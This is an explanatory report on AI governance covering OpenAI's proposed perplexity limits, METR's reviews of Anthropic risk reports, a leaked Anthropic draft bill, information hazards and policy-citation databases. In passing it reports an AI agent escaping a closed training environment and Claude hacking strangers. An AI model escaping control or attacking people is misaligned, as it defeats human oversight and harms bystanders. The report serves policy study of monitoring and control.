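This is also known as pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict a very large amount of text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward it for good results on tasks such as solving science problems or writing code. Perplexity measures only what the model learned in pretraining.

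GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model, at about 0.76, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these figures correspond to perplexities of about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. OpenAI expects more transformative abilities at log-perplexities between 0.70 and 0.68, or a perplexity of about 2.

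### What OpenAI proposed

The proposal to limit AI capability came from *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, dated 22 November 2026. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

Altman and Brockman took up the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could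 still monitor what models do.

Altman and Brockman did not propose a figure for the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty. Companies would probably disagree most about these points. Until someone proposes a figure, nobody can tell which company the limit would hold back, so companies risk little by supporting the idea.

However, OpenAI had already accepted some competitive disadvantages. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the perplexity figures would show competitors where the company stood. OpenAI also reports that it paused work on its strongest models after an AI agent broke out of a closed training environment in September, and that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. Shared limits would reduce that disadvantage, which is a good public reason for an agreement and also a commercial reason for OpenAI to want one.

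### What Anthropic replied

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan responded to Pachocki's essay by publishing the trend in Anthropic's pretraining loss and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, but argues that it misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that limiting loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

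*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives a good example of capability gains that pretraining loss doesn't measure. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but o3 had a capability score of 149 and GPT-4o only 127, largely because of reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity would have treated the two models the same.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress could continue under such a limit. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, capability scores at fixed perplexity rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open models, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result also holds for closed models such as OpenAI's, which is uncertain.

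A company held at 0.76 for a year might also discover how to reach 0.70, then do so as soon as the limit was lifted. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that someone could leak or steal the unused methods, so they would also restrict research on better training methods.

Kaplan most wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, which a limit on perplexity might not do. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. They still support the proposal because it would provide some time and companies could add other limits to it.

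Kaplan's objections are strong against a limit on perplexity alone, but Pachocki had proposed using other measurements too, and had acknowledged that a perplexity limit would miss progress outside pretraining. The two chief scientists seem to disagree more about how much weight to give perplexity than about the facts.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes other measures: how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides up its computing power. These are closer to the danger that worries Kaplan, but they also require more judgement. For instance, Calvin cites a figure that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of AI development tasks, but two companies could easily define leading a task differently.

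### What outsiders could verify

Two days after Pachocki's essay, the non-profit evaluator METR published an analysis of OpenAI's figures, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, by Cotra and Denain (2026) with Tom Cunningham. They fitted two straight lines to the scores of OpenAI's released models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

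Anyone can repeat that calculation, but only OpenAI can check the scores, because it measured them on text from its private codebase. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the sudden bend in the curve came from how OpenAI measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

Comparing companies is even harder, because their models split text into pieces in different ways. Suppose two equally good models both give the word "unhappy" a probability of 1/4. If one treats it as a single piece, its perplexity is 4. If the other splits it into "un" and "happy" and gives each a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2. OpenAI changed how it splits text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so even the trend across its own models might need correcting.

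Kaplan's charts show loss falling at both companies, but not which company is ahead. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily make a shared test set for all the companies. The third party would have to keep the text secret, because companies could otherwise train their models on it.

A shared test would not stop deliberate cheating. Larsen and colleagues imagine a company that trains a very capable model never to use the letter Z. The model would give any word containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would appear far below the limit. Auditors would quickly notice this trick, but they would have to read the company's training code and data to catch subtler ones.

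### What METR could publish about Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic has already let outsiders examine some of its private evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers the period to 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The report includes a review of this assessment by Claude, which isn't an independent check because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

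METR's review is much more useful. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (20 October), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

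Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes to the wording after hearing from Anthropic, but kept all its conclusions. METR had also seen examples in Anthropic's internal report that the public version leaves out, so readers can't judge them for themselves. METR said these examples led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

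The veto matters even though Anthropic didn't use it, because outsiders might never have learned of a review that Anthropic had blocked. METR also worked only from Anthropic's own report, so it could criticise the argument but not look for facts Anthropic had missed.

METR had more access and better terms for its next report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. The review draws on extensive private data as well as Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

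Access to the underlying data also lets reviewers catch simple mistakes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that the company had counted a missing answer in an internal survey as a "no". METR agreed with that report's conclusion too, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. In all three cases, a journalist could have accurately reported that METR agreed with Anthropic while leaving out most of what METR found.

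METR has had more freedom in reports that cover several companies. In the pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies had no right to approve the industry-wide text. METR warns that the pilot was not designed to hold companies robustly to account. Anthropic now plans to give evaluators from several organisations about the same access as its own risk staff.

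### ChatGPT data in an NBER paper

OpenAI used a more academic channel in September 2025, when NBER issued "How People Use ChatGPT" as a working paper. Its authors included OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and the Harvard economist David Deming. They estimated that about 10 per cent of the world's adults were using ChatGPT by July 2025. Over the previous year, the share of messages unrelated to work had grown from 53 per cent to more than 70 per cent.

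These figures come from OpenAI's private records of conversations, so no outside economist could have produced them without the company's help. To protect users, the researchers had language models sort the messages by topic and did not read them. They tested the sorting against human judgements on a public collection of chatbot conversations. Other researchers can examine that test but can't repeat the count of the private messages.

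The sample also left out companies' business accounts, so the figures probably understate how much people use ChatGPT for work. A legislator who wanted to know whether AI was replacing office staff would most need data from those accounts.

NBER's name suggests scholarly care, but NBER didn't have the paper refereed. Its rules bar authors from making policy recommendations but don't cover what a company chooses not to publish. The paper concludes that ChatGPT creates economic value by helping people make decisions, a research finding that OpenAI can also use in a meeting with officials.

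### The complaint from OpenAI's economist

Tom Cunningham, one of the paper's authors, left OpenAI the same month. In December 2025, *WIRED* reported that he had told colleagues in a parting message that the economic research team was torn between doing rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocacy arm. People familiar with the matter told the magazine that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish findings about AI's possible harm to the economy.

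OpenAI replied that the team does rigorous work that helps the public and policymakers understand AI's effects, including where it may cause disruption. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects. But he thought a company that releases AI should also build solutions to the problems it finds.

Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI could publish careful papers and still hold back the unwelcome ones. Outsiders can't settle the matter without a list of the studies the team started but didn't publish. The complaint deserves some weight because Cunningham knew the team's work from the inside, but much of the report relied on unnamed sources. Cunningham later joined METR and was the third contributor to its analysis of OpenAI's perplexity figures.

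### Private data and commercial interest

AI companies' papers are worth reading because their technical staff often know better than anyone else what their models can do. Some of the most useful disclosures also embarrass the company. Anthropic's August report revealed a lapse that outsiders could hardly have discovered: for eleven months, until April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not been running on contractors' conversations.

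Companies are less reliable when they interpret such facts. According to Calvin's list of complaints, Anthropic wrote to Congress that incidents in which Claude had hacked strangers were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from the letter, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled it better. By then the company had also filed to sell shares to the public, so it had a strong interest in how investors and legislators saw such incidents.

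Both sides of the dispute over perplexity have commercial interests. Between 2023 and late 2025, OpenAI improved its models almost entirely through the later stages of training, which a perplexity limit would not restrict. Anthropic would have to accept a limit on a measure that its main rival had chosen. These interests do not make either side's arguments wrong, and independent researchers had already raised most of Kaplan's objections.

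An official can reasonably use a company's measurements if someone independent has seen the underlying data, but should treat its policy advice much like any other lobbyist's. Selective publication is harder to guard against, though companies could help by announcing each study before they know its results, so that outsiders would notice if it were never published.

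## Private briefing and a draft AI bill that leaked

Much advice on AI policy reaches officials privately, in memos, phone calls or drafts, so outsiders can rarely study it. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a leaked example, a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Within three days, Anthropic promised to rewrite part of it.

### What the draft would have done

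*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) examines the 37-page text. Every page carries the words "Privileged & Confidential" and the date of the last edit, 29 September. The draft has an empty findings section, three possible titles and blanks for some of the figures. It never names Anthropic, but *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Bloomberg, 2026) quotes a statement that the draft represents the company's published proposals.

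The draft covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and has a revenue test of $500 million. The largest developers would publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents within days and pay outside evaluators to grade their models every 180 days. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Their pay couldn't depend on the result of the evaluation.

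To block a model, Commerce would have to petition a federal court in Washington, which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

States would lose the power to set their own rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation, but would keep their laws on children, privacy and consumer protection.

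### What critics found in the text

Safety advocates compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called Anthropic's version much weaker. An early draft of the FRONTIER Act required government-licensed auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who co-wrote the Byrd Rule memo, expected these evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits.

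The procedure for blocking a model drew the angriest response. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, so Calvin thought it would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now.

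Hashim adds that under the draft, Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The draft would also override many state laws, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. But Hashim says the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

These objections depend on the exact wording. A summary might have mentioned that a court would decide, but probably not which harms the judge had to weigh.

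### Anthropic's answer

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in a long post. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the post and disputes it point by point. Cimino said that policymakers had wanted to see the company's published framework as a bill, and that Anthropic had shared the draft with "a small number of congressional offices". He conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models.

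Cimino defended using the courts but agreed that the burden of proof shouldn't be so high that the government never uses the power. Mowshowitz wanted the government to be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards, because some AI accidents can't be undone.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in a December post, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) reproduces in full in Chinese translation. He admitted that the draft overrode too much state law and that he had never read it. He now wants federal rules to serve mainly as a minimum that states can exceed. But he isn't sure that Anthropic will write the new bill text Cimino promised, because a looser framework might be more useful to legislators drafting their own bills.

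Amodei also gave a better argument for involving the courts, which is that having to persuade a judge makes an agency prepare its case carefully. An agency that can block models at will may become lax because it never has to explain itself. This is reasonable, but it doesn't justify telling the court to weigh only the harm from blocking.

### What the leak made possible

Four months earlier, on 10 June, Anthropic had publicly asked Congress not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal one, as Rozen (2026) reported in *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*. In a framework published that month, Anthropic (2026) wanted any override of state law to be narrow, and listed evaluator licensing among the jobs that a federal law might take over. It also proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that companies couldn't pick the most lenient one, according to The Decoder.

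Amodei maintains that Anthropic has asked for the same things in private as in public. By his own account, though, the draft differed from the company's public position on state laws, and its lack of licensing looks like another difference. Without the leak, people who had read only the framework would not have known that the draft differed. An aide who saw only the draft could have mistaken it for Anthropic's considered position, but Amodei says it wasn't meant even as a first draft of a complete AI safety law.

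Open drafts get this kind of criticism sooner. Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of their bill in June, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection the same day. That month the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, also published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critical markup of OpenAI's proposed framework. It found that OpenAI had worked out the override of state laws in much more detail than the methods and institutions for testing models. If Anthropic had published its draft, it could have received similar criticism before any congressional office saw the bill.

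Amodei regrets that the draft looked like a complete bill, because people judged it as one after it leaked. The leak may also lead other companies to put less in writing, which would leave even less for outsiders to check.

### The case for briefing in private

The argument for private briefing has three premises:

1. Officials speak more freely when nobody will quote them.
2. Private advice can arrive in time for a decision.
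3. Dangerous information stays with the people who need it.

People probably do speak more candidly in private briefings. An aide can admit not knowing what a compute threshold is, or reveal which clause a senator would trade away. The Congressional Research Service keeps its memos to members confidential partly for this reason. In 2024 Amodei spent weeks on SB 1047, asking other AI companies what they objected to and writing alternative versions of the bill. He concluded that the bill would almost certainly fail unless at least one large company stayed neutral. Companies would be unlikely to have stated their terms for neutrality at a public hearing.

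But few people have such conversations. Amodei could phone California's governor to repeat Anthropic's position, while a charity with three staff would struggle to reach even an aide. Officials who rely on private advice will hear most from people who already have access, and nobody else can respond to what those officials were told.

Private advice also leaves gaps in the public record. Amodei says Anthropic wrote an earlier, stronger draft that became one of the sources for SB 53. If so, comparing the law with California's expert report misses one of the law's sources, and outsiders can't tell how much of Anthropic's draft survived.

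The second premise is mistaken because quick work need not be secret. Arnold and Bullock wrote their Byrd Rule memo quickly enough for it to be useful, and they still published it. Secrecy makes hurried work riskier because fewer people can catch the mistakes. Amodei calls the leaked bill a quick, practical attempt. An aide may have noticed that it overrode too much state law, but would have had little reason to warn the other offices.

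The third premise gives the best reason for secrecy, but it doesn't apply to Anthropic's bill, which contained nothing dangerous.

### When information is hazardous

In the 2011 paper *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and could cause harm or help someone cause it. The definition is broad enough to include story spoilers. Deciding whether to keep an information hazard secret therefore requires judging how bad and how likely the harm would be, and what people would lose by not knowing.

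Three of Bostrom's categories are useful here. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard comes from pointing out known information that a would-be attacker might have overlooked.

Suppose researchers find that an AI company's filter against requests for help with biological weapons has a weakness. Their report could have three parts, which need different treatment:

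| Part of the report | Main hazard | Who needs it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the filter fails and whether the company has fixed it | Attention | Legislators and the public | Publish, if necessary after a short delay |
| The general kind of weakness | Idea | Companies with similar filters | Warn them privately, publish after a fix |
| The exact requests that get through | Data | The company and trusted testers | Keep restricted |

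A legislator deciding whether to require outside tests needs only the first part. Keeping the whole report secret would protect the public from the third part but would also hide evidence that the company's own tests missed something.

The right delay depends on whether attackers already know about the weakness and whether anyone can fix it. Software security researchers have long faced the same problem. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, has usually given companies 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. A deadline like this works for a model on a company's own servers. If people have downloaded the model, the company can't repair their copies, so the details may stay dangerous for years.

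Companies also have an incentive to call embarrassing facts dangerous. Disclosing the gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters before the company closed it could have helped someone exploit it, but afterward the disclosure was mainly embarrassing. An outsider with access to the full report should therefore check what the company has removed, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report.

### Partly public formats

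A restricted annex lets an author publish the argument and withhold the dangerous details. In October 2024 the Biden White House published the main text of its national security memorandum on AI and kept an annex classified. Readers at least knew the annex existed, but they couldn't tell how much of the policy depended on it. This is a more serious problem for research, where the withheld part may contain the main evidence.

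A closed workshop can publish a summary. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together Chinese and Western scientists, who talk in private and then sign a public statement. After meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed "red lines" for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval. The signatories' names give such a statement weight, but a consensus text leaves out arguments that not everyone accepted. LawAI's proceedings from its Cambridge workshop did report disagreements.

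An author can also brief officials and then publish, as Arnold and Bullock did. This suits most legal and policy analysis, because officials get the advice in time and other experts can still correct it. Anthropic could have done the same by posting its draft, marked as unfinished, a week after sending it to Congress, while keeping its conversations with the congressional offices private.

### Whether the field needs more advocates

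Someone also has to take the research to officials. In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Washington advocacy group Center for AI Policy, argued in a series of online posts that too much AI governance funding goes to research and too little to advocacy. Green-Lowe estimated that there were about three researchers for every advocate working on American AI policy and thought the ratio should be reversed. Good proposals become "orphaned" when researchers have worked them out but nobody turns them into bill text or presses legislators to adopt them, and more papers can't solve that problem. Green-Lowe was also raising money for the group, so funders had reason to examine the estimate carefully.

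The ratio depends heavily on who counts as an advocate. LawAI's lawyers, for example, did both research and advocacy during the fight over the state-law moratorium. American tax law also limits how much lobbying charities can do and bars private foundations from earmarking grants for it, so some funders can't simply move their money into lobbying.

Advocates also need a workable proposal. Anthropic easily got its bill to congressional offices but later had to disown some of the wording. Bullock, who criticized the evaluators, studies AI law professionally.

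Advocacy can also backfire. Amodei believes that safety campaigners helped unite the opponents of regulation in 2025 and 2026 by pushing too strong a bill in SB 1047 and making the debate partisan. The bill would have regulated his company, and the campaigners could answer that the industry would have organised against any serious bill.

Green-Lowe's argument is strongest for proposals that are ready to use. By October 2026, for example, Congress already had a bill with stricter rules for evaluators. Another paper on licensing evaluators would probably have achieved less than a good briefing for the offices that had received Anthropic's draft. The argument is weaker for newer ideas, such as waiting periods to slow down AI systems that improve themselves. Amodei says Anthropic's policy team took a long time to turn its ideas on pacing into policy language, partly because AI companies had only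 just begun to try them.

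## Counting citations in policy documents

Universities and funders often measure the influence of research by counting policy citations, which are references to it in documents from governments, international bodies or think tanks. Anyone with access to the right database can get these counts for thousands of papers at once. But the counts don't measure uptake, which is the use of research in policy decisions, cited or not. A legislator can copy a clause from a paper without citing it, for example, and a paper that an official cites may have had no effect on the decision.

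### How Overton finds a reference

Many of these counts come from Overton, a commercial database that Euan Adie launched in 2019. *Characterising the policy landscape* (Adie, Hart and Shamash, 2026) puts the database at more than 21 million documents from over 2,600 sources. Overton's *Three things we've learned about policy citations* explains that the company collects documents written mainly by or for policymakers. These include white papers and draft bills, but also think-tank briefs, central banks' working papers and clinical guidelines. Many of their authors therefore have no power to make policy.

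Overton's *How are scholarly references matched in policy documents?* describes how the software finds references:

1. It splits each document into chunks, usually paragraphs.
2. It scores each chunk for signs of a reference, such as italics, authors' names or journal titles.
3. If the score is high enough, it tries to extract the title, year and source.
4. It searches for the work in Crossref, a register of scholarly publications, or in Overton's own collection of policy documents. It accepts a result that is similar enough to the original paragraph.

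The company would rather miss a reference than record a wrong one. For scholarly works, it aims to get at least 98 per cent of matches right and to find at least 80 per cent of references. If the software only just met both targets on documents containing 1,000 scholarly references, it would find 800, miss 200 and add about 16 false matches. The company says it finds at least 95 per cent of references to journal articles in most English-language sources.

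### Where errors enter

Overton can only collect public documents, so it has no confidential memos to members of Congress. Public documents can also disappear. In Crossref's *Drawing on the Research Nexus with Policy documents*, Adie explains that links break when governments redesign websites or merge departments. He adds that a single policy document may use four or five styles of reference, some of them incomplete. Other documents cite a news story about the research instead of the research itself.

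Overton's biggest gap for AI governance research is probably arXiv papers. Overton can match a reference to a scholarly paper only if the paper is in Crossref or Overton holds it separately as a policy document. arXiv registers its papers with a different agency, DataCite (Leiden Madtrics, *Crossref as a source of open bibliographic metadata for preprints*). SSRN uses Crossref (SSRN help page, *What is a DOI and how does it help my research?*). Overton could therefore match a reference to the SSRN draft of "Law-Following AI" but would probably miss one to the arXiv version of "Frontier AI Regulation".

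*MAIR* (2021) searched 196 policy documents from the OECD and the British foundation Nesta for arXiv numbers or matching titles and authors. It found that 37 of the documents, almost one in five, cited arXiv papers. Overton might catch some of these references if the papers later appeared in journals.

Other mistakes affect counts for particular people and institutions. Overton's *Using policy related metrics responsibly in research assessment* warns that the database treats an author as two people if they only sometimes use a middle initial. The database also misses many older books because they have no DOI, the permanent identifier that most journal articles have.

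*Following research into the halls of power* describes the United Nations University's attempt to count citations of its research in policy documents. Staff began with a list of the university's publications from OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, but several of the university's institutes weren't in it. Adding other sources turned up thousands more policy documents. One mistaken search setting returned almost the whole Overton database without an error message. Staff noticed because the number of results was absurd, but they could easily have missed a smaller mistake.

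### What 17.5 million documents contain

Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, examined all 17,522,124 documents that Overton held in June 2025. They found scholarly references in 7.7 per cent (about 1.35 million) and references to other policy documents in 10.6 per cent (about 1.86 million). About 16.2 million documents contain no scholarly reference that the software could match.

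The references are also concentrated in relatively few documents. The 1.35 million documents contain 23.7 million scholarly references, an average of about 18 each, but one document has 14,633. Murat and colleagues looked for the cited works in four academic databases and found 95.3 per cent in at least one. This check would catch an invalid identifier but not a match to the wrong paper.

The table combines their figures for each type of source. The last column multiplies the number of documents by the share that cite research.

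| Source | Documents | Share citing research | Documents citing research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 15.0 million | 4.7% | About 710,000 |
| Intergovernmental bodies | 1.4 million | 20.9% | About 290,000 |
| Think tanks | 1.05 million | 31.0% | About 330,000 |
| Other, such as repositories | 53,000 | 68.3% | About 36,000 |

Governments published 86 per cent of the policy documents but only about half of those that cite research, while think tanks published 6 per cent and about a quarter, respectively. A paper popular with think tanks can therefore be cited more easily than one that only officials read.

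Coverage varies by country and language too. The United States accounts for 40 per cent of the documents. English-language documents make up 67 per cent of the database and contain 83 per cent of the scholarly references. Japan supplies many documents, but the software finds few references in them. Murat and colleagues suggest that Japanese local governments may cite local literature that is hard to match.

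Documents on law and politics are less likely to cite research than those on health or the economy, and more likely to cite other policy documents. A legal scholar who works on AI can therefore expect fewer policy citations than a health economist whose work is equally useful.

The figure for governments may be low because officials ignore research, because they read it without citing it, or because the software misses their references. The counts alone can't distinguish between these explanations, so Murat and colleagues recommend interviews to find out how officials use research.

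### *Nature*, *Science* and AI policy

*Mapping science in artificial intelligence policy development* (Cabral and Salles-Filho, 2024, *Science and Public Policy*) used Overton to study AI policy documents and the research they cite. It found that the number of these documents had grown substantially since 2018, led by the United States, the EU and intergovernmental bodies. The United States was also the central producer and funder of the cited research, with notable contributions from other rich countries and China. The cited articles came mainly from journals with high impact factors, such as *Nature* and *Science*.

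The ranking of journals may partly reflect officials' preferences. An official who can't judge a technical paper might reasonably trust a famous journal. But Overton can match articles in those journals much more easily than it can match papers on arXiv, where AI researchers publish a great deal. The ranking also leaves out the other things officials cite. In the Congressional Research Service's 2025 report on regulating AI, only 5 of 170 footnotes began with an article from an academic or law journal.

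The prominence of American research is similarly hard to interpret, because the United States supplies far more documents to Overton than any other country and governments tend to cite research from their own universities. According to Overton, the 25 institutions that US government documents cite most are all American. To separate preference from coverage, researchers could take a random sample of AI policy documents, record every reference by hand and compare the results with Overton's.

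Research can also reach a policy document through another policy document. *How Does Scientific Research Influence Policymaking?* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,963 AI policy documents and more than 1.6 million citation links to research articles. About 6 per cent of the links were direct citations, while in the other 94 per cent the document cited another policy document that had cited the article. Intergovernmental bodies were often the intermediaries.

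A count of direct citations misses indirect links, where a policy document cites a report that cites the research. But an indirect link is weak evidence that anyone used the research. If a ministry cites an OECD report for its definition of AI, the ministry is indirectly linked to every article the report cites, including those on topics the ministry never considered.

### How many papers policy documents cite

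Most research is never cited in policy documents. According to *Sci2Pol* (2025), *Science cited in policy documents* (2024) matched 18.3 million publications from 2010–2019 with Overton and found that policy documents had cited 3.9 per cent of them. Overton reports an estimate of 5.8 per cent for Scopus-indexed articles from 2008–2016. *How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?* (2022) found 4.98 per cent for Scopus items with a DOI.

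These estimates depend on the database. Murat and colleagues cite a study that used Altmetric, Adie's earlier company, and found policy citations for only 1.12 per cent of papers from 2012–2018. Overton's figures are higher, probably because it collects more documents.

Citation rates in policy documents also vary greatly by field, from 0.93 per cent in mathematics and computer science to 12.34 per cent in the social sciences and humanities. A paper on licensing AI developers could belong to either group. Compared with its field's average, a single citation would look fairly ordinary in the social sciences but remarkable in computer science.

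Rankings based on policy citations are unstable because most cited papers have very few. *Overton* (Szomszor and Adie, 2022) examined 731,696 papers from 2010–2014 that had at least one policy citation, and found that 58 per cent had exactly one and only 3.4 per cent had ten or more. A second citation, perhaps from a friend at a think tank, would put a paper ahead of most other cited papers.

### Tests against British research assessments

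Szomszor and Adie also tested whether policy citations agree with other measures of influence. Adie runs Overton, which paid for the study, but he and Szomszor report weak results as well as strong ones.

They first used reports from holders of British public research grants, who must declare any influence on policy. Across 67,702 projects, the correlation between the number of reported policy outcomes and the number of citations in Overton was 0.42, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. When they counted only the outcomes that grant-holders reported as citations, the correlation fell to 0.32. The drop is surprising because reported citations should match a citation database better than other kinds of influence do.

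Another test used the 2014 Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national assessment of British universities. Expert panels scored case studies of research that had an effect outside universities. For each university's case studies in a field, Szomszor and Adie compared the share that got the top score with the share of cited papers that ranked highly for policy citations.

| Field | Correlation, papers in the top 10% | Correlation, papers in the top 25% |
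|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.52 | 0.33 (not significant) |
| Education | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Computer science | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Law | 0.16 (not significant) | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Politics | 0.07 (not significant) | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Mechanical engineering and related fields | 0.49 | 0.64 |

The results give some support for using policy citations in economics and education, but very little in law and politics, where much AI governance research belongs. The high figure for mechanical engineering is a reason for caution, since few people would expect that field's impact to come mainly through policy. The panels scored every kind of impact, including new products and medical treatments, and the published scores aren't broken down by case study.

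The test is also partly circular. Many case studies listed citations in policy documents as evidence of impact, so the panels may have based their scores on some of the same citations that Overton counts.

### Citing research without using it

In *The influence of public policy and administration expertise on policy*, Haunschild, Williams and Bornmann (2025) describe the policy scholar Carol Weiss's distinction between three ways officials use research. Instrumental use leads directly to a decision. Conceptual use changes how officials think about a problem. Symbolic use supports a position they already hold.

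A citation count adds together instrumental, conceptual and symbolic uses of research. In one survey that Haunschild and colleagues describe, 40 per cent of government respondents rated university research as at least moderately important for instrumental use, 60 per cent for conceptual use and 52 per cent for symbolic use. Conceptual use had the highest rating but may leave the fewest citations, because people seldom cite what first changed how they saw a problem.

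Reading the passages that cite research can show how much a policy document used it. *Quantifying the Relevance of Youth Research Cited in the US Policy Documents* (2025) mentions a study of Australian policies on compensation for transport injuries. Every reference in those documents supported the policy, but the documents made little use of the research evidence. Policymakers may have chosen their position first and looked for references afterwards.

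Authors also tend to cite people like themselves. Haunschild and colleagues describe a study of official and outside assessments of Brexit in which academics cited more academic sources, public servants more government sources, and think-tank researchers more think tanks.

### Three invented papers

Suppose three papers propose rules for reporting AI accidents. Paper A has 40 policy citations: 30 from think tanks allied with its authors, 6 from other think tanks, and 4 from governments and international bodies. Twelve of the 30 are in documents the authors wrote themselves. Paper B has no citations, but a legislative aide copied its definition of an "incident" into a bill that became law. Paper C has 12 citations, 8 from governments and international bodies and 4 from independent think tanks.

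| What the count includes | Paper A | Paper B | Paper C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All citations | 40 | 0 | 12 |
| No documents by the paper's own authors | 28 | 0 | 12 |
| No allied think tanks | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| Governments and international bodies only | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| All citations in the first two years | 35 | 0 | 2 |
| All citations in the next three years | 5 | 0 | 10 |

Paper A has by far the highest raw count and still leads without self-citations. Paper C leads when the count excludes citations from allied think tanks. It also does better after the first two years, perhaps because officials take longer to write their reports.

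Which of these rules to use depends on what the count is for. Someone measuring how widely an idea spread could reasonably include allied think tanks, since they may brief officials, but someone studying official use should exclude them. Deciding which think tanks are allies takes judgement, and Overton can't reliably remove even self-citations because it doesn't always match different versions of an author's name.

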